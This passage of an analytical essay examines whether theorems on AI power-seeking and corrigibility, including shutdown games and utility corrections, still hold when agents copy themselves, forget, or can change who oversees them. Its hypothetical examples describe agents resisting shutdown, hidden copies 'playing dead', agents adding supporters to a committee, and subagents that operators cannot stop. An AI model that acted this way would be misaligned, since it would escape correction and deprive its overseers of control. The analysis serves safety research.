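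This repair requires the instances to share a goal that doesn't refer to the instance that holds it. They must also coordinate as well as a single planner would, which is difficult if they can't communicate, because they then amount to one forgetful agent. Finally, the number of copies must be limited, because Turner and colleagues assume finitely many states and the state has to record which copies are running.

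The conclusion that the instance has no reason to resist being stopped assumes that rewards don't depend on which instances are running. If they do, there are seven final outcomes: A, B and C, each with the original either running or stopped, and one in which everything has stopped. All seven remain available if the original carries on now, since it can still stop later, whereas only four remain if it stops now. When the seven outcomes have different rewards, carrying on is strictly better in three sevenths of the possible reward assignments and makes no difference in the rest, so the theorem applies to the single instance again. The four-outcome model seems right for an agent that cares about a factory's output, and the seven-outcome model for one that cares about its own continued operation.

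### What the agent has to see and remember

The proof needs the agent to see the full state because it assumes that the agent can steer towards whichever outcome is best.

Suppose an agent without a copy has forgotten which of three doors leads to A, which to B and which to C. If it avoids shutdown, it gets each of the three with probability 1/3. Shutdown is now the better choice in 18 of the 24 ways to assign rewards of 10, 9, 8 and 0 to the four outcomes. The agent prefers to avoid shutdown only when shutdown is worth 0, because even when shutdown is worth 8, the other three outcomes average about 6.3.

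This shows that the theorem can fail for agents that forget how their options work. But forgetting doesn't always favour shutdown. With rewards of 10, 2, 1 and 0, the agent still avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 assignments, because the chance of getting 10 is worth more than a guaranteed 2.

Forgetting can also change where an agent would go to gain power. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues measure POWER for agents that know only some of their options. In their example, there are two outcomes on the left and three on the right, but reaching two of the three on the right requires finding particular actions among an astronomical number of useless ones. An agent that knows all its options has more POWER on the right, while one that hasn't found those actions has more on the left. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, POWER at the start is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one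 that knows how to reach three outcomes and 5/6 for one that knows how to reach all five. Turner and colleagues use the example to describe learning, but an agent that forgot what it had learned would go through the same stages in reverse.

One apparent solution is to count the agent's memory as part of the state, which lets a Markov decision process represent an agent that learns. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) suggest this in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* and add that such a process can nearly replicate any partly observed problem. The usual way to do this is to replace the hidden state with the agent's beliefs about it, which summarise everything the agent has observed. But a forgetful agent can't keep those beliefs up to date without a reliable record outside itself.

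### Agents without optimal policies

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent's policy is optimal. It covers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and assigns a probability to each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from shutdown to the other outcomes if, whenever it favours shutdown, some rearrangement of the parameter makes it favour the others. If n different rearrangements always do this and never produce the same parameter setting, at least n times as many settings favour the other outcomes as favour shutdown. In the four-outcome case without a copy, n is 3, so the split is again 18 to 6.

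Many unsophisticated procedures qualify. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, a procedure reads a number from 1 to 6 and steers Pac-Man into a ghost only if the number is 1. A procedure that steers him into the ghost whatever the number is doesn't qualify. They also consider the first move in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has five actions. If an agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the other four actions as favour "down".

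The proof only counts parameter settings and doesn't depend on transitions, memory or the number of agents, so it still holds when agents are copied or forget. But a modeller still has to check that the system is retargetable, and copying or forgetting can change whether it is. When resisting carries a penalty of 0.5, the original agent with a copy accepts its own shutdown in all 24 reward assignments. No rearrangement of the rewards makes it resist, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, though it does apply to the group. The theorem also doesn't apply to the agent that forgot its doors and faces rewards of 10, 9, 8 and 0, because 18 assignments favour shutdown and they can't each be paired with a different one of the other six.

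For trained agents, the parameter might be the reward function developers use in training. Turner and Tadepalli note that this reward changes the network during training but doesn't ensure that the trained agent will optimise reward in new situations. Krakovna and Kramar's 2023 result, also about trained agents, seems to relax the assumptions less. Gunter and colleagues describe it as a study of optimal policies in a Markov decision process where the environment changes significantly between training and deployment. The agent would therefore still need to see the full state, and a copy would presumably cause the same problem with the transitions.

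Gunter and colleagues ask whether an agent that accepts shutdown in testing will also accept it in a slightly different environment. They call some states safe, such as those where the agent has shut down. Suppose every policy within ε of optimal reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a similar enough environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal does so in fewer than N + 1 steps, unless it "plays dead". An agent plays dead if it enters a state that closely resembles a safe one but that it can later leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can make playing dead possible.

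A hidden copy could create such a state, since the original process would have halted as expected but the system could resume its work. Gunter and colleagues allow for this by letting the modeller count a shutdown as safe only if the agent hasn't created any remote subagents. They acknowledge that this may be hard to measure in practice.

### Rivals that adapt

Unlike a copy's goals, a rival's goals don't change when the agent's rewards are swapped. If the rival follows a fixed policy, it is part of the environment, and Turner and colleagues' theorem still holds. For example, if a rival always prevents A in the four-outcome case, the agent can still reach B and C, and it avoids shutdown in 16 of the 24 reward assignments.

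But suppose the rival works out what the agent wants and prevents whichever of A, B and C the agent likes best. If the agent avoids shutdown, it now gets its second choice of the three, which is better than shutdown in only 12 of the 24 assignments, so there is no longer a majority either way. If the rival can prevent the agent's two favourites, shutdown is better in 18 assignments. As with a copy, the theorem fails because the other agent's behaviour depends on the reward that the proof swaps.

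POWER also needs a new definition when several agents are choosing. One approach is to hold the other players' strategies fixed and measure how well one player could do by changing its own action, averaged over the goals it might have. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* reports a proof that POWER is scarce in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is another's loss.

Suppose two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins 1 if they match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. If both always choose heads, the first gets 1 and the second could get 1 by switching to tails, so their POWER adds up to 2. If both toss coins, neither can expect more than 1/2 whatever it does, so the total is 1. The total is lower in the second case because each player plays better and so leaves the other less to exploit.

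Now suppose that both win 1 when they match, as two copies with a shared goal would. Each has a POWER of 1/2 if both toss coins and 1 if both always choose heads, so better play now increases the total. The same post reports a partial result that POWER isn't scarce in games with a common payoff. This makes it less likely that copies with a shared goal would compete with each other for power, but it doesn't protect anyone whose goals differ from theirs.

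### Two agents in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, measured POWER in a simulated maze with two agents, one representing a human and the other an AI. The human agent learns the best policy for each of many random reward functions, and the experimenters then freeze those policies. The AI agent, which they assume learns much faster, trains against each frozen policy using random reward functions of its own. For the AI, this setup satisfies Turner and colleagues' assumption of fixed transitions, because changing the AI's rewards doesn't change the human's policy.

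The maze has 31 cells, so there are 961 combinations of positions for the two agents. Harris and simonsdsuo calculated each agent's POWER in every combination, and the correlation between the two agents' POWER. The agents' rewards were statistically independent, so one might expect a correlation near zero. In one version the agents could pass through each other, and in another they couldn't occupy the same cell.

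| | Can share a cell | Can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. For example, when short-sighted agents could share a cell, the human's POWER at the same position was 0.680 with the AI in a corridor and 0.653 with the AI at a junction.

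The ban on sharing a cell made short-sighted agents less competitive, because both lost POWER when next to each other and so did better apart. It made far-sighted agents more competitive, and the AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This effect appeared fairly abruptly at some γ above 0.9.

These results show that agents can come to value states competitively without having opposed goals. However, the "independent" goals in the experiment are linked, because a state includes both agents' positions, so each agent's random rewards depend partly on where the other is. If each agent cared only about its own position, and the two could pass through each other, neither could affect the other's POWER. The human also can't adapt once its policies are frozen, which gives the AI a larger advantage than a rival of similar speed would have. Two copies in the same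 maze would always receive the same rewards, so their POWER would be equal in every state.

### What the theorems don't predict

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) defends the claim that agents tend to seek power, but finds it less useful for prediction than one might hope. In his model, an agent moves through a finite decision tree and cares only about the final outcome. One position gives more power than another if it lets the agent choose from a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it.

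Most real choices involve trade-offs, though. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose, unless we know more about how those goals arise. With four outcomes, the proof compares these two positions:

- The agent can rule out one outcome, and each of the others then has a probability of 1/3.
- The agent can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, and each of the others then has a probability of 1/6.

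An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 gets 1 from ruling out the bad outcome and 5/6 from raising the probability of a good one, so it prefers the power to rule outcomes out. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 gets 1/3 from ruling out a bad outcome and 1/2 from raising the probability of the good one, so it prefers the power to make an outcome more likely. The forgetful agent with rewards of 10, 9, 8 and 0 resembles the first agent, which is why it usually preferred a certain shutdown to a gamble that could give it 0.

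Tarsney argues that the prediction that agents will seek power is much stronger for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power is useful for almost any goal. In a world with many powerful agents, where none can hope for near-absolute power and seeking power is risky, the theorems may be of little use for predicting what an agent will do.

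An agent can also seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all defer to any one friend's choice of topping, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they don't prove it.

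Part of Tarsney's case for survival depends on there being only one agent. A destroyed agent can do nothing, and a surviving agent could get the same result by choosing to do nothing, so survival never reduces its options and usually adds some. But if a copy carries on after the agent is destroyed, what happens next still depends on the agent's goals, and survival may add nothing. Tarsney also argues that free information never reduces an agent's options. This is true of a lone agent, but knowing more can leave an agent worse off when others respond to what it knows. The investment bot, for example, did better when it couldn't tell whether the trial was over.

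Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. The argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe requires agents to seek so much power that they permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues' theorems mainly show that agents would avoid shutdown. Avoiding shutdown would make a catastrophic plan harder to stop, but it doesn't show that agents would have such a plan. An agent might equally want POWER to benefit humanity or save the whales.

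Thorstad also argues that counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it harmlessly counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward assignments favour going there. If agents would go there, designers have an easy way to make them safe. But if a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much the same, the number of states was never a good reason to expect it to avoid shutdown.

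The copy examples support this objection. Going from four outcomes to seven changed whether a single instance had a reason to resist, even though the machines and programs were the same. A copy also makes stopping one instance a little like sending it to Dreamland, since many outcomes remain possible afterwards, but the copy may be doing something harmful.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that we can learn little from reassigned rewards about the values an agent will actually have. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and could not easily have had those values swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the options makes many more reward assignments favour a crime, but it doesn't make Thorstad much more likely to commit one.

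Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but think it may still be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney, who doesn't claim that real agents' goals will be random, says that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. These replies give reasons for caution, but neither shows that training is likely to produce the power-seeking goals counted in the theorems, which would take evidence about how training shapes an agent's goals.

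Among Thorstad's objections, only the one about disempowering humanity involves other agents. It draws on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might remove some of an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. The objections about Dreamland and reassigned rewards apply equally to a lone agent.

The number of agents does affect what a majority of reward functions would mean in practice, though Thorstad doesn't discuss this. Suppose training did pick one of the 24 assignments at random. Among a thousand separately trained agents, each without a copy, about 750 would avoid shutdown. A thousand copies of one agent would all have the same assignment, so there would be a three-in-four chance that all of them had a reason to resist being shut down together and a one-in-four chance that none did.

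## What if an agent's actions decide who exists?

The comparison between a thousand copies and a thousand separate agents took the number of agents as given, but an agent that can start copies of itself sets that number. Its actions may also affect who gives it orders and who benefits from its work, as when it helps a company hire a new supervisor. Formal models usually fix, before anyone acts, which artificial agents people need to oversee and which people's or agents' wishes or welfare count.

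Suppose a modeller describes a committee's oversight as an off-switch game with one agent and one human, but the agent can get two friendly people appointed to the committee. The model can represent this only as an action that makes approval more likely, so it looks the same as giving the committee better evidence. Similarly, if the agent starts a copy of itself, this appears in the model only as a way of working faster, and the model doesn't show that the operators now have two processes to stop.

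A modeller who adds the missing members to the model still has to decide how to compare outcomes with different numbers of members, which is the central question of population ethics.

### Same people, same number, different number

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (2017) sorts choices by whether the same people would exist in both outcomes and, if not, whether the same number of people would.

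- In a same-people case, Ruth is pregnant and can take a treatment that will let her child live to 80 instead of 40.
- In a same-number case, Clare can conceive a child now who will live to 40, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to 80.
- In a different-number case, any child Sarah has will live to 40, and she must decide whether to have one at all.

For software, the corresponding choices might be updating a running agent, replacing it with another, and starting a second one.

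If Clare doesn't wait to have a child, the child she has will have a life worth living and would otherwise never have existed. Her choice is therefore worse for nobody, yet Parfit thinks it leads to the worse outcome. He calls this the non-identity problem. An agent designed only to avoid making anyone worse off would have no reason to reject Clare's choice.

### Harsanyi's theorem

A designer who wants an agent to serve several people has to combine their interests somehow. The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for adding them up. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states his aggregation theorem for a finite population and for lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. It has three conditions:

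- The overall ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- So does each person's own ranking, which orders lotteries by how good they are for that person.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that a sum can represent the overall ranking:

value of lottery p = Σᵢ Σₓ p(x)uᵢ(x).

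Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x, and uᵢ(x) is its utility for person i on a suitably chosen scale. Critics such as Amartya Sen have questioned whether these utilities measure well-being, but Greaves defends Harsanyi on this point.

Greaves's statement explicitly assumes a fixed population. The second and third conditions rely on this assumption because they require every person to have a ranking of every lottery. If some outcomes don't contain a particular person, it isn't clear how good those outcomes are for that person.

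Even if every person had such a ranking, there would still be a choice between maximising the sum of utilities and maximising their mean. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, notes that the two are equivalent only if the number of people is constant. With five people in every outcome, the mean is always a fifth of the sum, so both give the same ranking. If one outcome has five people and another has six, the two rankings can differ.

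Later work extends Harsanyi's theorem to changing populations. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas prove one theorem for constant populations and another for variable ones, and arrive at expected total utility if individual rankings satisfy expected utility theory. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) derives a family of rules that includes expected total utilitarianism, and finds that letting the population vary removes the need for one contentious assumption. Any such extension has to add a way of comparing populations of different sizes.

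### Three rules for creating an agent

Suppose two agents each have a welfare of 10, and their welfare counts morally. They can create nobody, one agent with a welfare of 8, or five agents with a welfare of 2 each. Creating others doesn't change the original two agents' welfare. The total rule adds up everyone's welfare, and the average rule divides that total by the number of agents. A critical-level rule subtracts a constant, here 4, from each agent's welfare before adding.

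| | Create nobody | Create one at 8 | Create five at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Average | 10 | 9.3 | 4.3 |
| Critical level of 4 | 12 | 16 | 2 |

Each rule favours a different option, and Greaves describes the drawbacks of each in *Population axiology*. The total rule leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population, however well off, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Here, 21 agents with a welfare of 1 would be better than the original two. Since software is easy to copy, an agent that followed this rule could have a reason to fill every available server.

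The average rule avoids that conclusion, but it counts adding a good life as a loss whenever that life is below average. It can even favour adding a bad life over adding several good ones, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. For example, adding one agent with a welfare of −1 would give an average of 6.3, while adding five agents at 2 would give 4.3.

The critical-level rule has the same problem, since it gives 7 for the one miserable agent and 2 for the five contented ones. It also ranks 121 agents with a welfare of 4.1 above the original two. Raising the critical level makes that result easier to accept, because the lives in the large population are then better, but it makes the Sadistic Conclusion worse. Greaves reports several proofs that no rule can satisfy all the conditions people find compelling, so designers can't expect to find a rule without a serious drawback.

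Copies raise another difficulty. In *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, Thornley points out that views which subtract a constant for each life depend on what counts as the same life. Suppose the agent with a welfare of 8 is a copy, and we treat it as a branch of the original's life. The critical-level rule then subtracts 4 twice instead of three times, and the result rises from 16 to 20. The total stays at 28, but the average rises from 9.3 to 14, so making the copy is now better under the average rule. Thornley takes this dependence on identity as a reason to prefer the total view.

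### Neutrality about numbers

Many people would reject all three rules because they don't think adding someone to the world is good or bad in itself. In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) quotes Jan Narveson's slogan that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome observes that economists rely on this intuition when they value road safety by counting the lives saved but not the descendants those people will have.

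An agent with this attitude towards copies wouldn't see more copies as an improvement, which sounds safe. But Broome shows that "neutral" can't mean "equally good". If creating an agent at 8 and creating one at 2 were each exactly as good as creating nobody, they would be as good as each other, yet creating one at 8 is clearly better. Neutrality therefore requires a gap in the ranking, where neither option is better and they aren't equally good either. In the same way, someone may be unable to rank pistachio against mint ice cream, even after the mint improves.

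Bader, in *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, defends a view with many such gaps. Let D and D′ be two populations, |D| the number of people in D, and V(x) how good person x's life is for x. On Bader's same-number utilitarianism,

D ≥ D′ if and only if |D| = |D′| and the sum of V(x) over D is at least the sum over D′.

Bader's reason is that morality should be about what is good for people, not about filling the world with happiness. To say that existing is better for someone than never existing, we would need two lives to compare, and there is only one. A life that never happens also has no features that could make it good or bad. But an impartial ranking can still compare outcomes in which different people exist, as long as the number of people is the same. Clare's choice to wait therefore ranks as better, while Sarah's two options remain unranked.

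### The likeness to POST

Under POST, an agent can have preferences between histories of the same length but has none between histories of different lengths. In a footnote, Thornley calls POST an analogue of Bader's view, which compares populations only when they are the same size. In both cases, no improvement to an option, however large, makes it comparable to one of a different length or size. Thornley calls this global incompleteness. Most people's incompleteness is local, meaning that changing one option can be enough to create a preference. For example, Thornley has no preference between mint and pistachio ice cream, but would choose the pistachio if the mint had raisins in it.

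Bader's proposal, though, is about which outcomes are better and supplies the ranking within each size, whereas POST describes how an agent chooses and permits almost any preferences within each length. Thornley only needs to argue that engineers can train an agent to choose as if there were a gap between longer and shorter lives, not that a longer life is no better than a shorter one.

This difference protects POST from one objection to Bader. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, argues that a difference in numbers alone can't explain why two populations are incomparable. The most convincing cases of incomparability involve a conflict of values, as when Sartre's student had to choose between fighting in a war and caring for his mother. This objection is a problem for a theory of what is good, but not for a training target.

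### Would the agent stay neutral about copying itself?

Suppose designers adapted POST so that an agent had preferences only between outcomes with the same number of agents. As with the lists of shutdown times for a group of copies, an agent that could set this number exactly would choose at random whether to copy itself. But if every number is possible whatever the agent does, the agent won't give anything up to make a copy more likely.

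The agent also won't give anything up to make copies less likely. Suppose a software fault will probably start 99 copies, and the agent could probably prevent this by giving up one paperclip. For any given number of copies, it has one more paperclip if it leaves the fault alone, so it does nothing. If the fault also speeds up the agent's own work, the agent has a reason to cause it, even though it doesn't seek copies for their own sake.

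Replacement is another weak point. If the designers count the agents running at any one time, deleting a cautious agent and starting a more productive one leaves the number unchanged. The agent can prefer this replacement and give something up to bring it about. Broome counts everyone who ever lives. By that method, the replacement would increase the number by one, but every routine restart might do the same.

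### Problems that carry over from population ethics

Greaves objects that Bader's view leaves too much unranked. Even if adding one person would turn everyone else's life from bliss into hell, the view doesn't rank the smaller, blissful population above the larger, hellish one, because they differ in size. An agent whose preferences had the same gaps would choose between them at random if it were certain how many people each option would produce.

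Making the agent uncertain about how many copies of it exist only partly solves this problem. Suppose a second copy would overload a hospital's computers. The agent would consider ways to reduce the damage if there were two copies, but it would give up nothing to make a second copy less likely, even though the second copy would cause the harm.

Another problem is that neutrality can be "greedy", meaning that an added life cancels out a harm to someone else. Harvard's page on Broome's book, *John Broome, “Weighing Lives”*, gives the argument, and the figures below illustrate it.

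| | First agent | Second agent | Added agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | doesn't exist |
| B | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 6 |

C is better than B because it has the same number of agents and a higher total. If adding an agent is neutral, C should be worse than A, since the second agent loses 1. But B is worse than C, so B would also be worse than A, and adding an agent would not be neutral. So C can't be worse than A, and adding the agent must have cancelled out the second agent's loss.

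Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, replies that greediness is not an unacceptable feature of neutrality. Greediness seems harder to accept in an agent that can easily make copies. On Bader's view, adding one individual can cancel a loss of any size. An agent with the same gaps in its preferences would no longer prefer to avoid a harmful plan if the plan included making a copy. It could also end up worse off in stages, by creating an agent and later removing one in a way that harms those who remain.

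Copying is also more like fission, the imagined division of one person into two, than like having a child. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley describes Anna, who can either live a life with a welfare of 80 or have surgeons split her brain between two new bodies. If she splits, her life before the operation has a welfare of 70, and the two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, each have a welfare of 100. Bader's view doesn't rank these outcomes because splitting increases the population. Thornley argues that splitting is better for Anna, who is connected to both successors in every way that could matter to her survival, and wonderful for Lefty and Righty.

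One could avoid this by not counting Lefty and Righty as extra people. But Thornley points out that the total view's problems then return, since splitting everyone into enough barely worthwhile lives would count as an improvement. Designers face a similar choice about copies. If a copy counts as a new agent, neutrality about numbers applies to it, along with the gaps. If it counts as more of the same agent, neutrality doesn't limit copying. Unlike philosophers, designers can stipulate an answer, such as counting running processes, but an agent might get around that by running two lines of work inside one process.

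### Obeying a group that the agent can change

These difficulties concern what an agent values. An agent that simply obeys a group also needs a settled answer about who belongs to the group. The following example is invented.

Suppose an agent must obey the majority of a five-member committee. It values a project at 10, but the members oppose the project by three votes to two. The agent can arrange for new people to join, though each one reduces its payoff by 1. If it adds two supporters, the committee approves the project by four votes to three, and the agent gets 10 − 2 = 8 instead of 0. It has obeyed the majority throughout, and none of the original members has changed their mind. If copies of the agent could be members, adding votes might barely reduce its payoff.

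Whether the agent has a reason to add members depends on why it defers. In the off-switch game, an agent asks because it can learn from the human's answer whether an action is good. If it wants what the original five want, it learns nothing from votes it can predict, so it gains nothing by adding voters. But if the designers define its utility as the share of current members who get what they want, adding enough supporters raises its utility. With two new supporters, going ahead satisfies four members in seven (57%), which is less than the three in five (60%) satisfied by respecting the original vote. With three new supporters, going ahead satisfies five in eight (62.5%), so the agent has a reason to change the group even though it cares only about satisfying the group.

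Whether changing the membership can block a shutdown also depends on the voting rule. If any one member can order a shutdown, adding members can't block it, but removing members can. If the decision must be unanimous, adding one loyal member is enough to block it.

### Three ways to define the group

The designers could tell the agent to obey a majority of the surviving people who were members on a certain date. They could instead name five overseers and require three of their votes for any decision. Or they could let membership change but give no weight to members the agent created or brought into the group. The table shows how each rule handles ordinary changes.

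| | An overseer dies | Someone replaces an overseer | The group legitimately adds a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members on a fixed date | The group shrinks | The former overseer keeps the vote | The new member has no vote |
| Named overseers | Three votes become harder to reach | The former overseer keeps the vote | The new member has no vote |
| No weight to created members | A successor can take over | The successor has no vote if the agent helped to recruit them | The new member has no vote if the agent helped to recruit them |

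Fixing the date prevents the agent from adding votes later, but the agent can still gain if opponents die. If two of the three opponents die, the project passes by two votes to one. If the designers update the date every year, the agent also has a reason to add supporters just before each update.

If the rules name the overseers and require three votes, the agent no longer gains from those deaths, because two supporters still can't approve the project. But after three deaths, too few overseers remain to approve anything or order a shutdown. The designers would have to name substitutes in advance or let someone edit the list, and whoever can edit the list then controls the agent.

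Giving no weight to members the agent created handles turnover best, but it requires a judgement about what the agent caused. A broad definition of causing would take away a properly appointed overseer's vote because the agent screened the applications, while a narrow one would let the agent persuade the chair to appoint its supporters. The rule also doesn't address the removal of members.

Fixing the date resembles presentism, which counts only the welfare of people who exist now. Presentism can't rank a future of blissful lives above one of hellish lives if nobody in either future exists yet. Excluding created members resembles necessitarianism, which counts only people who will exist whatever we choose. Greaves criticises both views. Suppose a new agent would have a welfare of −50 under the first plan and 50 under the second, while an existing agent would have 10 under the first and 9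 under the second. If these are the only options, necessitarianism favours the second plan, because the new agent will exist either way and its welfare counts. Adding the option of not creating the new agent makes the first plan better than the second, because the new agent's welfare no longer counts.

These objections concern welfare rather than votes. Denying a vote to members the agent created may be a sensible precaution, but it doesn't follow that their suffering shouldn't count. Designers can use separate lists for who gives orders and whose welfare matters.

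A more flexible repair lets the existing members admit and replace others through a procedure that the agent can't influence. In the example, the three opponents could refuse to admit the two supporters, and the committee could still fill a vacancy after a death. The guarantee of deference then holds as long as membership doesn't depend on what the agent does. A small committee might come close to meeting that condition, but a group that includes future generations can't. As Parfit notes, most choices change the details of people's lives enough to affect who is later conceived, and these effects spread over time.

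## Can guarantees be extended to everything an agent creates?

Designers can't fix the membership of a group that includes future generations, but they have more control over software. They can make every copy respond to the same signal, or give an agent a reason to build only successors that accept correction. They can also change the agent's reward so that it loses nothing when people correct what it has built. Each method extends a proof about one agent to others, but only under conditions that the original proof didn't need.

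### Treating all copies as one planner

The simplest repair is to keep the theorem and change what "the agent" refers to. This worked for utility indifference when the correction depended on every copy's action, for the off-switch game when the copies submitted a joint request, and for Turner and colleagues' theorem about avoiding shutdown when the copies chose a joint action.

In each case, the copies need a common goal that doesn't refer to the particular copy that holds it. They also need either shared information or a plan they agreed on before separating. For a shutdown guarantee, one signal must also reach every copy, including those that start later.

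*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) describes a design in which an operations centre regularly sends a signed message that permits the agent to keep its present goal. The agent's software treats a missing message as a press of the stop button. Holtman had a single agent in mind, but the design would also suit copies because each one contains the same check. Nobody has to connect a new copy to the button, and a copy that loses contact stops. However, a successor that the agent writes from scratch might lack the check. Copies could also forward the messages to one another, so operators might be unable to stop one copy without stopping all of them.

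Copies that start out identical may not stay identical. Suppose two copies share a shutdown button and each values finishing its work at 10, so the engineers add a correction of 10 after a press. The copies then train on different data, and the second comes to value finishing at 6. It now expects 6 if nobody presses the button and 10 if somebody does, so it has a reason to get both copies shut down. If the engineers lower the correction to 8, the first copy has a reason to resist a press and the second still has a reason to invite one. Giving each copy its own correction would solve this, but the engineers would then have to treat the copies as two agents.

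Copies that differ only in their information can keep following the agreed plan. But a copy that learns something the plan didn't cover may expect to do better by departing from it, much as the absent-minded driver does when he reaches a junction.

### Successors that keep the correction

Holtman's paper, first released in 2019, assumes a single planner in its model. The agent's actions are all the commands it could send to any machine or subagent that might exist, and commands to those that don't exist have no effect. Subagents are otherwise treated as part of the physical world. The agent's reward function is too, so an action can change it. The agent judges any such change by its current reward function.

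In the running example, an agent manages a car factory. A petrol car is worth 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car is always worth 1. They will press the button at the end of the sixth step, but the agent can give up some production to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, it lobbies for a later one.

Let R_N be the reward function before a press and R_S the one after it. Let V(R) be the value, by R's own standard, that an agent pursuing R could expect from the current state. When someone presses the button, the agent receives a single payment of

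V(R_N) − V(R_S).

In the simulations, an agent with this correction doesn't lobby.

Soares and colleagues use a similar formula, but their subtracted term reflects whatever the agent has built, so the harm from a disobedient successor cancels out. Holtman instead subtracts what an agent with the present R_S would achieve. Suppose that amount is 12, and the agent could replace itself with a successor whose altered R_S would lead it to achieve only 7, measured by the present R_S. The correction still subtracts 12, so an agent that makes the change expects to be 5 worse off after a press. Holtman proves that the agent therefore prefers to keep R_S as long as there is some chance of a press.

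This proof doesn't carry over to subagents. An unstoppable assembly line that keeps making petrol cars lowers what any agent could achieve under R_S, so it lowers both the agent's reward after a button press and the amount subtracted. In a simulation where a stoppable line and an unstoppable one cost the same, the corrected agent was indifferent between them. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 whenever V(R_S) fell below 5, and the agent built the stoppable line.

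The threshold leaves gaps. In an invented example, V(R_S) would be 60 with a stoppable production line and 10 with an unstoppable one. Neither value triggers the penalty, so the agent will build whichever line takes fewer resources. Holtman describes another gap, a line that makes only petrol engines. R_S counts finished cars, so engines built after someone presses the stop button incur no penalty.

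For such cases, Holtman relies on an "emergent incentive". An advanced agent in an uncertain world will probably want subagents it can stop and redirect, because its plans may change. Holtman assumes this incentive is strong enough and welcomes further safeguards.

The assumption seems doubtful as a basis for shutdown. It gives the agent a reason to build subagents that it can stop itself, but its operators may not be able to stop them. In the simulation, the main agent sends the stop signal to the assembly line, so if operators halted the main agent first, the line might never receive the signal. Before the shutdown button is pressed, the corrected agent also plans roughly as if nobody will ever press it, so a press is not one of the changes of plan it wants to prepare for.

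The proofs require three conditions. First, the agent's best action must always leave its reward function intact. This condition can fail if someone offers the agent a large enough bribe to remove the correction. Second, the rewards must not depend on which reward function the agent holds. Third, the world's response to the agent's actions must not depend on this either.

Self-copying breaks the last condition, although Holtman doesn't discuss this case. A new copy contains whatever reward function the original had, so the same action produces different worlds depending on that function. Holtman found that without this condition, the agent may build a device that sabotages electric car production if it detects that the agent's reward function is exactly R_S. The real agent's reward function is never exactly R_S, because it also contains the correction and the rules for the button. The sabotage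 therefore happens only in the calculation of V(R_S), where it increases the correction. Holtman gives a more complex correction that doesn't need this condition.

### Five rewards in strict priority

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* begins with an impossibility result about agents that maximise a single stream of rewards. The environment contains a shutdown action that gives a reward of 0 forever, a tampering action that fixes all later rewards at more than twice the normal maximum, and catastrophic states that the reward function wrongly scores as positive. According to the proposition, no reward function meets all five desiderata of Soares and colleagues in every environment of this kind. The agent avoids shutdown whenever continuing is worth more than 0, and it tampers whenever it can. It also enters catastrophic states if they lead to a large enough reward.

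The paper's alternative scores each round in five ways, called heads.

| Head | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| Switch access | 0, minus any change in the expected chance that the off switch works |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | 0, minus the average change in a set of auxiliary measures of the world |
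| Task | Between −B and B |

The agent adds up the scores using weights that decrease down the list. The gaps between the weights must be large enough that waiting, truthfulness and low impact each outweigh everything below them. If B is 1 and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 are sufficient. Acting without approval then loses 20 on deference and gains at most 19 elsewhere (12 on truthfulness, 5 on impact and 2 on the task), so the agent waits.

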